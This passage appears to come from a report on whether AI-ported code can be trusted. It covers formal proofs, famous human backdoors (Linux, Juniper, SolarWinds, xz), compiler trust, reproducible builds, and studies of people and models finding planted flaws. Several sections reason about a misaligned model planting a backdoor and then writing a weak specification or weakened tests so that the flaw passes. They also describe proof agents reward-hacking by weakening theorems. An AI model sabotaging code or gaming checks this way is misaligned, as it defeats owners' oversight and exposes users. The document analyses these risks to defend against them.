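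OpenNET reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When a target needed a fix, the theorem holds only for the repaired version, so users of the old version don't benefit from the proof until they update.

As far as anyone knows, these bugs were accidents, but the proofs also rule out any planted flaw that violates the same property.

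### The size of the proofs, and seL4

OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, and that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Smith (2026) gives the same total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, but Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks.

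For comparison, Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4, the operating system kernel from the previous section, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009 and took 20 person-years to prove correct. Each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. At that rate, proving GitHub's 800,000-line Copilot runtime correct would have taken more than 1,800 person-years.

The seL4 proof, however, establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. The other effort proved only the absence of crashes, a far weaker property, which accounts for part of the saving.

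The rest comes from having a model write the proofs, which Kleppmann considers one of the best uses for language models. As with R2C2, the checker rejects a false proof whether the model was careless or dishonest, so nobody needs to read the proofs.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

According to EconoTimes, each theorem applies only to a single-threaded program in one self-contained file, with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover faults from threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when the program starts) or misbehaving hardware.

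Few people run the libraries under the conditions used in the proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most users have x86 or ARM processors and link dynamically to glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. The proofs used musl, a simpler standard library, and they are no evidence about glibc's code, which can be very different. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, the function `strcmp` takes 14 instructions, including four jumps. The glibc version used on the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

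Zellic, the firm that audited Ubuntu's Rust commands, is working on this gap with V12. They began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a proof about complete runs of an x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. The program was a single-threaded, self-contained file, so dynamic linking has yet to be covered.

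When the concern is sabotage, the choice of property leaves more uncovered than any of these conditions. A login function can accept a second password without ever crashing, and a program can send a private key to a stranger and then exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Many backdoors would fit that description. The no-crash proofs rule out backdoors that rely on a memory error in the code the proofs cover, but a saboteur who knew of the proofs would choose another kind.

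### Stronger properties: a Linux parser and Signal

Stating a property closer to what an owner wants takes more thought about the particular program. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in such proofs, rewrote a C parser from Linux in Rust. The C code counted the items in its input to decide how much memory to set aside, then wrote them there in a second pass. If the count was too low, the second pass wrote past the end of that memory, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2024-53104.

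The property for the Rust version is that if the input satisfies the parser's own validation rules, parsing finishes without a panic, which is Rust's way of stopping with an error. On malformed input, the parser is meant to panic instead of making the bad write. Runtime Verification proved the core of this property, that the first pass never counts fewer items than the second pass writes, but the full theorem is unfinished. Even for a single parser, a property specific to the program can take more work to prove than a general one such as "never crashes".

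The company has also proved a theorem about Rust code already in the kernel, without changing the code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports that Linux contains over 90,000 lines of Rust, some of which parse data from untrusted sources.

Proofs of security properties have gone furthest in cryptography, because cryptographers already defined security mathematically. Verified cryptographic code runs in the Linux kernel (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*), and OpenNET reports that Python uses such code too. The most ambitious recent case is libsignal, the mostly Rust library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of the unmodified code at the level of machine instructions.

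The proofs cover forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that opens a conversation are proved as well. A port that reused old keys would never crash, but it would violate forward secrecy, so the proof would fail.

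A person guided one agent in writing the specification in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq, so the agents did not choose what to prove. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives over three million.

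The theorem covers only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the compiled file was a test harness for one-to-one sessions and messages and did not contain all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and key generation among the parts left out. Omitting key generation is a serious gap where sabotage is a concern, because none of the proved properties protects the messages if somebody can predict the keys.

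### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to all this work is that a valid proof can still protect nothing. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, argue this in detail. Proof checkers can confirm that a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem is what the owner wanted.

When an AI model reads code and writes its own formal version, that version may omit an error path, and every proof about it will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a formal description of the code that the database Etcd uses to keep copies of its data in agreement. That code implements a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's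 code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the program.

Proofs about compiled code avoid this error because they start from the program's actual instructions, but they need models of the processor and Linux instead. Keles considers this a small improvement, since both models are large and people have to validate them.

A wrong theorem can be harder to spot than a wrong definition. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the FaithformBench study, which gave AI systems mathematical claims to translate into Lean. One claim was deliberately false: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system produced this:

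```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition can never be true. A theorem with an impossible condition is true whatever it concludes, so Lean would accept a proof of it. A theorem about a login function could have the same problem. Every login function satisfies "for every text that is both empty and eight characters long, access is refused", because no such text exists.

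FaithformBench found silent corrections like this one in all the specially trained translation systems it tested. The systems that were best at translating true claims made these corrections most often, perhaps because they had learned to produce statements that can be proved.

Other studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite have measured how often this happens. In one, an AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. Some left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

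Most of these figures come from mathematics and descriptions of system designs, so they are not error rates for ported code, but they do show that compiling and passing a proof checker is poor evidence that a specification is right. An expert may miss the error too. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert's attempt in 2025 to formalize a research paper with Claude Code. The agent sometimes made a conceptual mistake that caused no error message, wrote its misunderstanding into the comments, and relied on those comments later. More than 60% of the resulting code was definitions, and Lean's checker cannot verify that definitions express what was intended.

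Keles argues that when researchers announced that seL4 was "formally verified", other experts could assume the theorem wasn't trivial, because the researchers had staked years of work and their reputations on it. AI has removed the need for those years of work. Keles guesses that the volume of "verified" software has grown perhaps a thousandfold, and wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved.

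Software around a verified part can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. A jmason.ie post of the same title (2026) quotes the outcome of 105 million runs. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the application code, which is good evidence for the proofs, but it found two bugs outside the part they covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the program needs to run.

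### How people check a specification

The usual answer to the objection is that specifications are short enough for people to read. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves from the proof to the specification, but considers this progress because a specification is much quicker to write. In the Signal work, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the description of the processor. At a minute a line, one person could read those 26,000 lines in about eleven working weeks, but would need more than 50 years to read the proofs.

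Eleven weeks is still a lot of reading for one library, and reading does not guarantee understanding. Leip notes that some of the work is shared, because the same description of a processor serves every program that runs on it. Each new program then adds only its own specification. Reviewers also need to know what else they are relying on. For its proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a computation ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation lists the theorem statements, any axioms and the tools that translated the code into Lean.

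Those tools matter because they can replace the model's own reading of the code. Tolmach and Klaus want the formal version of a program to come from a translator with fixed rules, ideally one that has been proved correct. Fixing a faulty rule then removes the error everywhere the rule was applied, as with rule-based ports.

If a model writes the formal version, people can test it against the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean line by line. They ran each translation and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. A second agent then had to approve the work, and 4,071 functions have passed so far. Anthropic and Theorem used a similar check on a larger unit. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus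 proof that it follows a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases. In both projects, differential testing checks the description on which the proof depends, with the same blind spots as before.

Specifications themselves can be tested on programs that are known to be wrong. This is mutation testing turned around: a good specification should reject every wrong program, and if it accepts one, it is too weak. Three possible specifications for the login function show how this works:

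| Login function | "Never crashes" | "Yes" only for the password | "Yes" for the password and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Refuses everyone | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Admits everyone | accepted | rejected | rejected |

The middle column shows the property from the start of this section. It keeps intruders out, but it also permits a function that locks out the owner, which may also be sabotage. The test takes little work and needs no expertise in logic, but its result depends on which wrong programs people thought to try.

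### Who writes the specification

All of these checks assume that errors in a specification are accidental. If a misaligned model writes both the code and the specification, it can choose a specification that the flaw it planted does not violate, much as a model that ports the tests can weaken them. The checker would accept the valid proof, but the owner would be worse off than with no proof, because people would stop looking for flaws.

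This can happen without a hidden aim. Tolmach and Klaus observe that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Companies have begun to guard against it. Axiom, which verified circuits for two families of cryptographic hash functions, uses a tool named Lean comparator to make sure that its agent has not tampered with the theorem, citing "reward hacking and other potentially adversarial AI behavior." DeepMind's rule that a proof must match the approved specification serves the same purpose.

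These locks protect a statement once people have approved it. They don't help if the model drafted the statement and reviewers missed a gap in it, so it matters where the first draft came from. The no-crash proofs are fairly safe from this problem because the fuzz tests already existed and were converted to theorems automatically, which gave Claude little influence over what it had to prove. Their weakness is that the fuzz tests check very little.

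A list of forbidden acts also protects only against the acts on it, and a model that has read the list can do harm in other ways. A complete specification like seL4's leaves much less room, since any wrong result violates it, but hardly any ordinary program has one. The owner of a port does have the old program, which the model did not write. A refinement proof like R2C2's in effect uses the old program as the specification, so it would expose a second password that the model had added to the port. A person then needs to write separate security properties mainly for what the old program got wrong or left undefined, which takes much less writing than a complete specification.

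## Backdoors written by people, and how they came to light

Nearly all the flaws described so far were accidents. The best evidence about deliberate ones comes from backdoors found in real programs. Four cases have good public records: the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) in 2003, Juniper Networks' firewalls in 2015, SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020, and the compression package xz Utils in 2024. The Linux backdoor lasted less than a day, and Juniper's lasted more than three years.

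### Linux: two copies that disagreed

In 2003 the Linux developers kept the master copy of their source code in BitKeeper and a second copy in an older system, CVS, for developers who disliked BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that every change to the master copy carried a pointer to the record of its approval. On November 4 an intruder changed a file in the CVS copy without approval. The change added two lines that would have let any program take full control of the machine by making a particular request.

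BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, exported the master copy to the CVS server automatically. Every night it also compared checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents, to confirm that the two copies matched, and one night they did not. McVoy (2003), BitMover's founder, reported the discrepancy the next day in *BK2CVS problem* as an annoyance and "not a big deal." He noted that three entries had no approval pointer and that the developer named in them denied writing them. About two hours later, mailing list readers who had seen the added lines recognized a backdoor, which McVoy admitted he had missed. By his account, BitMover found and corrected the change in less than 24 hours.

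The checksum comparison flagged the file before anyone understood what the lines did. It required no judgment about the code, because the two files were supposed to be identical. *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks* (Poulsen, 2003) quotes a security consultant who called the code "indistinguishable from an accidental bug". A reviewer who came across it might have corrected it as a mistake and never looked for an intruder.

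The change never entered the master copy. It could have reached an official release only if a developer had built on the altered CVS file and submitted the result to Linus Torvalds, who led the project. Lemos (2003) reports in *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled* that only people using the CVS copy were exposed. Nobody has identified who wrote the change.

People can't check a rewrite against the old program this way, because almost every line is different. Once they have reviewed the new code, they can use the method again by keeping a copy where the model cannot change it and comparing everything they later build or publish with that copy.

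### Juniper: a changed constant

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls encrypted connections between offices using keys from a random-number generator called Dual EC. Its output depends on a fixed constant. Anyone who knows a secret number related to that constant can predict later output from a small sample, but the numbers look random to everyone else. Sometime before August 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's constant with another.

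Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of the firewall's software. Official releases contained the intruder's constant until December 2015. A second change added a fixed password that gave full control of the device, though sources differ on whether this happened in 2013 or 2014.

The altered generator passed every check for three years. Nobody could detect the change by examining its output, which was indistinguishable from that of earlier versions. The software's self-test ran the generator from a known starting point and compared the result with a stored answer, but the intruder had changed the stored answer too.

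Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper learned in 2012 that hackers had stolen the software's source code from an engineer's computer. The company investigated the break-in but did not realize that the hackers had come back and altered the code on a server where it prepared new releases. Bloomberg's sources attribute the attack to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, but China's foreign ministry did not accept that attribution.

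People finally exposed the changes by reading the code. Worrall (2015), in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, says only that Juniper found "unauthorized code" during an internal code review, and the company has never explained what prompted the review. An outside firm then helped search the rest of the source. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, reports that the search found no further unauthorized code.

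Comparing the generator's output with an earlier version's would have revealed the change here if both started from the same point, because different constants produce different numbers. The self-test made this comparison, but anyone who could edit the code could also edit the expected answer. If Juniper had kept the old answer, or an old release, somewhere the intruder could not reach, the test would have failed on the first altered build. An owner who lets a model port both a program and its tests has the same weakness.

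The old version was not known to be safe, though. Juniper had designed the software so that a second generator would scramble Dual EC's output, which would have made the secret number useless. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran because of a programming error. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers introduced the error in 2008. An accredited laboratory certified the software without noticing it, and several experienced researchers missed it even though they already suspected a bug in that routine. Anyone comparing new code with a release from 2008 to 2012 would have taken the error for correct behavior. Juniper's initial repair restored its original constant, although the company has never shown how it chose that constant or whether anyone knew the matching secret number.

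### SolarWinds: clean source, altered program

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. The company found that intruders had tampered only with the automated system that builds Orion, making it add a backdoor during compilation. The source code was unchanged, so reading every line in the repository, or proving theorems about it, would not have revealed the backdoor.

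The intrusion was slow and careful. Dark Reading (2021) reports that the attackers were probing SolarWinds' network by January 2019. According to the company, the October 2019 release contained a trial run that only tested whether they could insert code. The attackers began adding the backdoor itself to builds on February 20, 2020, and customers received the affected builds between March and June. The attackers then removed their tool from the build system, still unnoticed. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

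FireEye, a security company, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first affected release, while investigating a breach of its own systems. It traced the breach to its SolarWinds server. According to The Record, its staff examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code before they isolated the backdoor. Chief executive Kevin Mandia said there was "no magical wand" for finding backdoors in purchased software, and that only thousands of hours of earlier forensic work had led them to decompile Orion. iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* reports that FireEye notified SolarWinds on December 12.

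FireEye had a reason to look because the attackers had used the backdoor. Most customers never got that warning, and FireEye would not have either if the attackers had waited.

To detect tampering during a build, it is more useful to compare the shipped program with another build of the same source on a different machine than with the previous release. New releases are supposed to differ from old ones, and in Orion's case the attackers had already altered the October 2019 version in their trial run. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to compromise all three in the same way to avoid detection.

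### xz: slow logins

The person who published the xz backdoor appears to have been one of the project's maintainers. xz is a free compression package. Its library, liblzma, is present in many Linux systems and can be loaded into the program that handles remote logins over SSH. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) lists the affected releases as 5.6.0, from late February, and 5.6.1, from March 9. The backdoor became public on March 29, about five weeks after it first shipped.

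The xz backdoor came to light because a software developer was curious about some odd symptoms. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes SSH logins that used a lot of processor time on Debian's development version, and errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory misuse. Freund first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then found the backdoor in the official xz releases.

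One part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, the packaged source files that Linux distributions download, so a reviewer reading the public repository would not have seen all of it. Checking the archives' signatures would not have exposed it either. Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list that whoever was responsible clearly held the project's signing key and could have altered older archives too. Delalande (2024) quotes Freund's judgment that the maintainer was either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise, and that a compromise looked less likely because the maintainer had discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

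An ordinary differential test would have compressed and decompressed files with the old and new versions, and would probably have found no difference, because the backdoor targeted logins. Comparing login times between the two versions would have revealed a slowdown. Few of the test harnesses used for AI translations record running time, except to measure performance. A timing comparison would be easy to add for security-critical code, but an unexplained slowdown usually has an innocent cause, and somebody has to care enough to track it down.

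### Thompson's argument about compilers

The SolarWinds attackers corrupted the build and left the source clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a more troubling version of this attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He argued that people can't vouch for a program by reading its source if they don't trust the compiler, and that reading the compiler's source doesn't solve the problem.

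Suppose a compiler adds a second password whenever it compiles the one-line Rust login function from the opening section. The source remains clean, but the compiled program lets in anyone who knows the second password.

Reading the compiler's source as well and building a new compiler from it may not remove the backdoor, because people normally compile each new version of a compiler with an earlier one. A corrupted compiler could recognize that it was compiling a compiler and pass its hidden behavior on to the result. The source of both the login function and the compiler would then be clean, but every compiler built this way would still be corrupted. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from code they have reason to distrust, and noted that the same applies to other tools that handle programs, down to a processor's microcode.

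Proofs about compiled code avoid part of the problem. For everything else, somebody has to establish that the compiler does what its source describes.

### Diverse double-compiling, step by step

David A. Wheeler devised a way to detect a backdoored compiler by using a second compiler written independently of the suspect one. He described the method in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

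Call the suspect compiler A and its source code S. Call the second compiler T. Write X(S) for the program that a compiler X produces when it compiles S. In the simplest case, where A was built from S by a copy of itself, the procedure is:

1. Compile S with A, and check that A(S) is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself, which the later comparison depends on.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B, so B = T(S).
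3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C, so C = B(S).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will almost certainly not be identical to A, because T is a different compiler and generates different machine instructions. But if A has no backdoor, A and B are both faithful builds of the same source, so they should behave the same way. A compiler's behavior is its output, so A and B should compile S into identical files, and C should therefore be identical to A.

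If A contains hidden behavior that isn't in S, A will differ from C. A took no part in making B or C, so it couldn't pass the hidden behavior on, and C is a faithful build of S.

T can be slow, produce inefficient programs, or even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as it compiles S correctly. The test also requires that S be the source that A supposedly came from, and that S avoid features whose results the language does not specify. The compiler must give the same output each time for the same input. The attacker must not control the computer that runs the test or the tool that compares the files.

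Given those assumptions, Wheeler proved formally that a match means A corresponds to S. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, whose corruption the method detected. A mismatch is less conclusive than a match, because it can come from an ordinary defect rather than an attack. Wheeler's first comparisons for a small C compiler failed because of such defects in that compiler.

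If S itself contains a backdoor, A and C will both contain it and still match, so a match does not mean that A is safe. Somebody still has to read the source, though diverse double-compiling makes reading it worthwhile.

The method also depends on T being independent. Wheeler argued that an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. If one AI model had rewritten both, an owner worried about that model could no longer rely on that argument.

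### Reproducible builds

For ordinary programs, a simpler check is often enough. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. People who don't trust the publisher can build the program themselves and compare the result with the published file. SolarWinds' three environments provide a similar check, but only SolarWinds can inspect them.

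Most software isn't reproducible without some work. Builds often record the date, the name of a folder, or the order in which a computer listed its files, and a difference in any of these changes the result. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes.* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports rebuilding more than 700,000 packages from versions of the Nix software collection dated 2017 to 2023. Depending on the version, between 69% and 91% came out identical, and the share rose over time. Recorded build dates accounted for about 15% of the failures. Nix is designed to control the conditions of a build, so its rates are probably higher than those for software in general. The rates also measure how much can be reproduced, which is more than people routinely check.

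The four cases show how much depends on which source the second build starts from. Assuming reproducible builds, a comparison with the tampered version would have come out like this:

| Case | Rebuilt from the source files used for the tampered version | Rebuilt from a separate copy of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Match | Difference, if built from the master copy |
| Juniper | Match | Difference, if an unaltered copy existed |
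| SolarWinds | Difference | Difference |
| xz | Match | Difference, if built from the public repository |

SolarWinds is the only case where a rebuild would have exposed the backdoor wherever the source came from, because the build system added it. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its official archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Building from the repository would have produced a different file, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference might not have seemed suspicious.

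### Signed build records

A build record, often called provenance or an attestation, lists the source version a build service used, the instructions it followed, and the checksum of the file it produced. The service signs the record, so any later change invalidates the signature. SLSA, a framework that began at Google, describes what these records should contain and how well protected the service should be. The JavaScript package registry npm has supported signed records since 2023, and the Python registry PyPI since 2024, but publishers can still release packages without them.

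The xz archives had an ordinary signature, which shows only who approved a file. A build record would also have shown whether an independent service produced the archive from the public repository, and users who required one would have had reason to reject an archive assembled by hand. But a record is only as reliable as the service that signs it. In SolarWinds' case, the attackers controlled the build system, which could have signed a record naming the correct, clean source for a file that contained a backdoor. A second build from that source on an independent system would have produced a file without the backdoor, showing that the record was false.

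All of these methods address the third question from the opening section, whether the shipped program came from the code that passed the checks. They can't show that the code is secure or behaves like the old program. If a model put a backdoor in the Rust source and the reviewers missed it, every untampered rebuild would contain the backdoor, and every build record would still be accurate.

### What human cases can say about AI authors

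The four cases show that deliberate flaws can pass source review, certification, code signing and breach investigations. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they include only backdoors that were found. Poulsen quotes a researcher, Mark Loveless, who took the Linux attempt as grounds to speculate that backdoors are far more common than people imagine. He may be right, but four cases can't settle it. The durations are biased too. A backdoor that is never found lasts longer than any in the record, so the typical backdoor may well last longer than these did.

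Comparison exposed the Linux change within a day, while the other methods took weeks, months or years. That speed was partly luck, so the difference alone doesn't show that comparison is the better method. The intruder altered the copy that a program was already checking against another, and could not alter both.

Several of these authors were outsiders who had to break in, and people also caught them, or came close, through signs of the intrusion. The Linux intruder left entries under another developer's name, Juniper found signs of theft years before it found the altered code, and FireEye followed forensic evidence. A misaligned model would leave no such signs, because a model asked to rewrite a program already has permission to change every line. Its backdoor would arrive in an ordinary, approved contribution. The xz case is the closest parallel, because the backdoor came through a maintainer's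 account with the authority to publish releases, so there was no break-in to detect.

Human authors also work slowly. SolarWinds' attackers spent more than a year inside the network before they shipped a backdoor. The Linux and Juniper changes were tiny additions to programs that other people already knew, so a reviewer who looked at the right file had only a few altered lines to explain. In a fast port like Bun's, every line is new, so none stands out as a change. AI's speed gives reviewers far more places to search, though it doesn't show that a model would hide a flaw better than a person would.

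It would also make it harder to recover after a backdoor is found. After Juniper found its two changes, its staff could search the code most likely to hold more, which handled encryption, private connections and logins. When xz's backdoor became public, Liguori warned against trusting the project's older archives, and Delalande wanted extra scrutiny of Linux kernel changes involving the same person. Those checks were manageable, but if investigators traced a backdoor to a model that writes most of a company's code, the same precaution would apply to most of what the company runs and to every program the model had rewritten for anyone else.

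## How well people and models find planted flaws in review

Slow logins, rather than code review, led to the discovery of the xz backdoor, but one case can't show how often review works. Experiments with planted flaws can measure this because the researchers know where the flaws are. In tests of both people and AI models, even good reviewers missed many of them.

### Experiments on developers

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a new feature of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years' experience as professional developers. The researchers had put one vulnerability in the code and did not mention security beforehand. For 80 participants it was SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 52 of them (65%) found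 it. The other 66 got code that accepted a negative number where it shouldn't, and only 14 (21%) noticed. Both flaws come from failing to check input, but SQL injection is a standard topic in security courses.

The researchers then told the 80 people who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Twenty found it on a second reading, and the other 60 still missed it.

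A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), gave the instruction at the start. Its 150 participants reviewed a 160-line code change for registering website users. The change contained two well-known vulnerabilities: it could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated algorithm.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
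|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking people to look for security problems cost nothing and made them much more likely to find the flaws. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was made for this code. Some participants who had received no such instructions said they had been concentrating on other things or didn't know about the flaw, and one assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Two security engineers who tried the task during its design found both flaws, so expertise probably helps, though two people are too few to measure how much.

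The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, so a company's own engineers might do better. But the researchers chose common flaws and did not design them to escape notice, whereas a saboteur probably would.

### From 160 lines to a million

Reviewers do worse as changes grow. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a change of five short files with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. Swapping the two files made no difference to how often developers found one of the bugs, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would have found that bug in the first file, about a quarter would have found it in the fifth. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 GitHub pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments.

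*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance to its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

Bun's port added about a million lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research advising people to review no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. To finish in the 11 days the port took, Bun would have needed about 57 people reviewing for eight hours every day. The experiments used at most a few hundred lines, so nobody knows what share of the flaws those 57 people would find. They would also have to notice flaws that depend on code split between two reviewers.

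### AI reviewers on known vulnerabilities

AI models don't get tired by the fifth file, and they can read a million lines in the time available. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a vulnerability that people discovered later. The models could read the rest of the code but got no hint about the flaw, and a model got credit only if it correctly explained the cause.

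Grok 4.6 did best, finding 78.1% of the planted flaws. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were close enough behind that the differences could be due to chance, while MiniMax M3 found only 32.5%. Models are improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 76.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.6 sol in the same set-up. Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, but a second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that listed a problem.

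The averages don't show two weaknesses that matter for a rewrite. The models found only 51.5% of logic errors, compared with 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, and a port to Rust removes many memory-safety flaws but few logic errors. They also found only 38.5% of flaws that involved five or more files, compared with 69.6% of those that could be understood from one file. None of the changes exceeded 30 files or 2,000 changed lines.

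In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a relevant file but gave the wrong explanation. An owner who acts on such a report may repair something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduced MalPR-Bench, a benchmark that measures this difference between rejecting a bad change and identifying what is wrong with it. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that AI reviewers often block a pull request without identifying its flaw.

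Tests on a company's own code give similar detection rates. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 57% of the vulnerabilities when given the 40 pull requests that had introduced them. Sonnet 4.6 found 69% when given 49 snapshots of the codebase that each contained a vulnerability. With so few cases, the true rates could easily be 12 to 15 points higher or lower. The researchers also worry that they fitted their instructions too closely to these examples.

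Neither study measured false alarms. Yang and colleagues also gave the models repaired versions of the changes, and 60% to 97% of the reviews, depending on the model, still listed at least one problem. Some of those problems may have been real, but a person would have to read every report to find out. Finding more flaws also tends to require more reading. A security-review program from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's detection rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the changes it finished reviewing, but it reported more than three times as many findings, at about ten times the typical cost.

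### Searching for planted backdoors

The vulnerabilities in those studies were accidental. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in open-source network software and compiled it. They then asked AI agents to find the backdoors without the source code but with the tools people use to analyze compiled programs. Their benchmark, BinaryAudit, is public.

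The best model in their report, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of backdoors that a skilled person could have spotted fairly easily. In one failure, the model reached the right function but treated the function's ability to run commands as a normal feature, without checking where the commands came from. On clean programs, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor 28% of the time.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, shows that the best models differ greatly in false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and raised none. But the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, so that version's true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. These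 models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

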